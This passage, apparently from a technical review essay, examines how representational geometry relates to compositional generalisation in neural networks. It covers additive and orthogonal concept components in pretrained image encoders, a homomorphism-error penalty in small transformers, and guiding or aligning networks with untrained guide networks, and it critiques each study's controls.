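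- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, some region of the vector space receives exactly that combination from the readout.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any valid training set classifies every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to the values of each concept.

The proof assumes a fixed encoder, concepts with two values each, and a readout trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. For k concepts, the valid training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets containing one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Under these assumptions, the vector for each image must be a sum with one component per concept, and the change in the vector from cat to dog must be perpendicular to the change from day to night.

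An example with two concepts shows why the right angle matters. In both encoders, each of the four vectors below is the sum of an animal component and a lighting component. The vectors form a rectangle in one encoder and a slanted parallelogram in the other.

| Photograph | Rectangle | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat by day | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog at night | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
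| Cat at night | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

On data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If the training set lacks only the dog at night, this boundary between cats and dogs is a vertical line at 0.5 in both encoders. In the rectangle, the dog at night lies at 0 on the horizontal axis, on the correct side. In the parallelogram it lies at 1, so the readout classifies it as a cat. If the training set lacks only the cat at night, the boundary in the parallelogram is slanted and classifies all four photographs correctly. Whether the parallelogram generalises therefore depends on which combination is missing, which violates both transferability and stability.

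The slanted boundary is a suitable readout for the parallelogram, which fits an earlier sufficient condition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if vectors are sums of sufficiently independent concept components, two training combinations per concept value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten colours and ten letters, 20 of the 100 combinations would suffice. That classifier uses the additive structure explicitly, whereas the orthogonality requirement concerns what ordinary gradient descent finds. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse of their own result, that additive and orthogonal components are sufficient for generalisation in the same binary setting.

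A full matrix of Euclidean distances can show whether an encoder has this geometry. If the components are additive and perpendicular, the squared distance between two images is a sum of fixed contributions, one for each concept in which they differ. The rectangle's diagonals both have a squared length of 2, whereas the parallelogram's have squared lengths of 5 (dog by day to cat at night) and 1 (cat by day to dog at night). The matrix therefore shows the structure, but not why generalisation would require it.

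### Additive structure in pretrained image models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images and captions, while DINO learns from images alone. On datasets that vary concepts such as shape, size and position, they estimated the component for each concept value by averaging the vectors of all images with that value. They then measured how much of the variance a sum of these components explains, after rescaling so that a few dominant directions would not determine the result.

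The sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the pretrained models and 12% to 42% in the random baseline. Changes in different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. So pretrained models have only part of the structure the theorem requires.

They also trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a separate 10%. On all three datasets, models with more additive vectors were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The relationship held as the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%.

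The theorem makes a causal reading of this correlation more plausible but does not establish it. More or better pretraining data could have made vectors more additive and, separately, made each concept easier to recognise. The stability condition is also very demanding. Real encoders are trained on a single dataset, not on every valid alternative, so a model could generalise well in practice without meeting it, as the parallelogram does when the right combination is missing.

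An easy control would keep the encoder fixed and apply an invertible linear map to its vectors before training the readouts. Such a map preserves additivity and all the information in the vectors, but it can make the components less orthogonal, as in the table. If accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the components became less orthogonal, the loss of orthogonality would be responsible. To test additivity, the researcher could add to the vectors a component that depends on the whole combination, and compare the effect with that of random noise of the same size.

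### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, try to change internal structure during training. They use small transformers that translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into "jump jump". A homomorphism is a map that preserves the way things combine. If a network's representation is close to one, the same rule should give the hidden vector for "jump twice" from the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the vector for "walk twice" from those for "walk" and "twice".

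Let Φ(e) be the hidden vector for an expression e, and let ∘ combine two expressions. The homomorphism error of a layer is the average of

‖Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) − Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)‖²

over pairs of expressions, where ⋆ is an operator that a small model learns from examples. An and Du compute one version for modifiers such as "twice" and another for sequences such as "look then walk". They average each over three types of operator.

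To vary generalisation, the researchers added noise to the training commands by inserting between 0 and 15 meaningless words alongside the two basic actions. The test commands had no noise but contained 5 to 12 actions, so the test measures productive generalisation. As the noise increased, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while the sequence error barely changed. Across noise levels, a quadratic or cubic curve relating modifier error to accuracy accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

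The researchers varied the noise, which could have been a shared cause, raising the error and lowering the accuracy through separate mechanisms. Depth hardly affected either quantity in networks of one to ten layers, so this experiment provides no evidence that the error explains differences between architectures.

An and Du then added the modifier error to the training loss as a penalty in two of the four layers. With the same seeds and noise levels, the penalty reduced the modifier error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and raised accuracy on the longer commands (p = 0.023). The sequence error also fell, although the penalty did not target it. The experiment used five seeds, so the evidence for better accuracy is moderate.

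A more basic problem with the penalty is that the operator receives the vectors for "jump" and "twice" and has to predict a vector for "jump twice" that is defined as their average. An operator that averages its two inputs would have zero error whatever the network had learned. The measured error therefore partly reflects how well a small model learns to average, which is easier if the hidden vectors are small or vary little. If all the vectors shrank to a tenth of their length and the operator were rescaled to match, its squared error would fall by a factor of 100 without the representation becoming more compositional.

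The penalty did improve generalisation, but it may have done so simply by restricting the size or variety of hidden vectors. To rule this out, a researcher could train networks with an equally strong penalty on vector length, or with a version of the original penalty that pairs each phrase with the wrong parts. The target should also come from the network's own response to the whole phrase, such as its vector at the last word, instead of an average of the inputs to the operator.

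A similarity matrix of the commands could have shown that noise rearranged their representations and that the penalty rearranged them again, but not whether either rearrangement affected accuracy. Unlike the homomorphism error, an RSA score based on cosines would at least not have changed if all the vectors had shrunk uniformly.

### Changing the data instead of the representation

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) reports an intervention with a much larger effect and a better control. Networks were first trained on facts about artificial worlds that left one rule ambiguous. The researchers then continued training from the same weights, with or without one additional fact that resolved the ambiguity. After 2,000 epochs, networks with the extra fact got 77%, 100% and 100% of the unseen compositions right at the three depths tested, compared with 11%, 3% and 3% without it.

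The geometry changed along with the accuracy. The extra fact reduced the geometric error by factors of 1.8, 30 and 36 at the three depths, while in the branch without it, the error changed by at most 4%. Both branches started from identical weights, so the extra fact must have caused both changes.

The added fact could have affected the geometry and the accuracy separately, so this does not show that the geometry caused the accuracy. The researchers did predict the time to recovery, usually to within one evaluation interval, which supports their account of the learning process. A direct test of the geometry's role could add the fact while preventing the hidden layer from changing, or impose the new geometry without adding the fact.

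### Guiding one architecture with another

If architecture affects generalisation through representation, then giving one architecture the representational structure of another should transfer some of the benefit. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* describes an experiment of this kind by Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues, who presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They call the method guidance. A target network learns its task while an additional loss term pulls its layers towards those of a frozen guide network:

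total loss = task loss + Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over pairs of target and guide layers at corresponding depths. The guide affects the target only through CKA, so it passes on neither weights nor answers, only how similar its layers make the inputs in each batch.

The target networks had designs that usually do badly at their task. The fully connected networks had no convolutions, and the plain convolutional network lacked a ResNet's shortcuts around blocks of layers. The table shows averages over five seeds. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

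| Target | Guide | Task and measure | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (%) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Wide fully connected network | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (%) | 34.1 | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| Plain convolutional network | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| RNN | Transformer | Copying a sequence, accuracy (%) | 14.4 | 23.3 | 42.6 |
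| Transformer | RNN | Parity of a bit string, accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| RNN | Transformer | Text prediction, perplexity | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

A trained guide helped in every case, but the improvement could have come from what the guide had learned about the task. Untrained guides are more informative because they have learned nothing about it. An untrained ResNet-18 has a top-5 accuracy of only 0.2% on ImageNet, yet it improved both fully connected networks. An untrained transformer also improved the RNN at copying and at predicting text. In two cases, the untrained guide helped more than the trained one. Ordinary distillation, which trains a network to imitate a teacher's outputs, failed completely when the teacher was untrained.

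Untrained guides did not help the plain convolutional network or the transformer on parity. The researchers suggest that a plain convolutional network and a ResNet arrange images in similar ways before training, so an untrained guide adds little.

The result held when an RSA score replaced CKA, with the deep fully connected network reaching 11.0% with a trained guide and 11.7% with an untrained one. Guidance also changed which images the target networks got wrong. When the researchers guided one fully connected network with a ResNet and another with a vision transformer, the overlap between the two networks' errors came to match the overlap between their guides' errors, which a generic improvement in training would not explain.

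Some of the gains are small compared with the difference between the architectures. With guidance, the deep fully connected network reached 13.1% accuracy, while a trained ResNet-18 reaches 89.2%. The fully connected network's accuracy without a guide was so low that guidance may mainly have made it trainable. Guidance could also act as a general constraint that any guide would supply. A brief warm-up with random noise as input was enough to stop the fully connected network from overfitting, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a better starting point.

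### Separating the guide's architecture from the effect of alignment

In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (November 2026), Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung provide several of the missing controls. They align the target network with an untrained guide network before training, then discard the guide. Aligned and ordinary networks have the same training budget and settings and differ only in their starting weights.

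Deeper guides improved shallower targets in ResNets, vision transformers, ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional design) and GPT-2 language models. The largest gains were about four percentage points on ImageNet and about four points of perplexity on text. A guide with the target's own architecture made little difference, and a shallower one usually left performance unchanged or slightly worse. The benefit grew with the guide's depth. For example, a ResNet-10 gained more from a ResNet-152 than from a ResNet-50. If alignment helped merely because it adjusted the weights before training, the guide's depth should not have mattered so much.

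A short derivation explains how the starting similarity matrix could have this effect. Let the rows of H be the last hidden layer's activation vectors for a batch of inputs, and let the outputs be F = HV, where the output weights V start at zero. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and η the step size. The gradient for V is HᵀG, so after one step V = −ηHᵀG and

F = −ηHHᵀG = −ηKG.

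Here K = HHᵀ is the dot-product matrix of the hidden layer. The hidden layers do not change in this step because their gradient passes through V, which is zero. The similarity matrix K therefore determines how correcting an error on one input changes the output for every other input. In the three-input example, correcting an error on b, the cat at night, changes the output for the other cat by the same amount in Network 1, but changes the output for the dog instead in Network 2.

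If the target and the guide have nearly the same dot-product matrix, their outputs change in nearly the same way. Subramaniam and colleagues prove that, after the first training step, these changes differ by at most η‖G‖ times the largest factor by which the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector. This bound covers only that step and is small only if the matrices are close, which a high CKA does not ensure. But aligned ResNets and vision transformers also stayed closer to their guides during later training than ordinary ones did.

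These experiments give the best evidence so far that architecture affects generalisation partly through the network's representation. They show that changing how a network arranges inputs before training alters its performance after training. Comparing similarity matrices alone would have shown only that shallow and deep networks arrange inputs differently before training.

Alignment changes a network's weights as well as its similarity matrix, and may, for example, alter the size of the gradients in early layers. Alignment on random noise also improved performance, so the benefit does not require the guide's arrangement of real images during alignment. A useful control would shuffle the guide's activation vectors among the inputs, using one fixed permutation for the whole alignment set. This would preserve the eigenvalues of the guide's matrix but change which inputs are similar. If alignment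 to the shuffled guide improved performance just as much, the particular arrangement of inputs could not be the reason.

The ImageNet and text results also measure in-distribution generalisation, and better performance may come from a closer fit to the training data. Comparing aligned and ordinary networks at the same training loss would help to separate better generalisation from closer fit. To address the question raised by the gCOG study, a researcher could align an RNN with an untrained cross-attention transformer, train the RNN on scenes with at most five distractors, and test it on scenes with 40. An RNN aligned with another untrained RNN would serve as the control.
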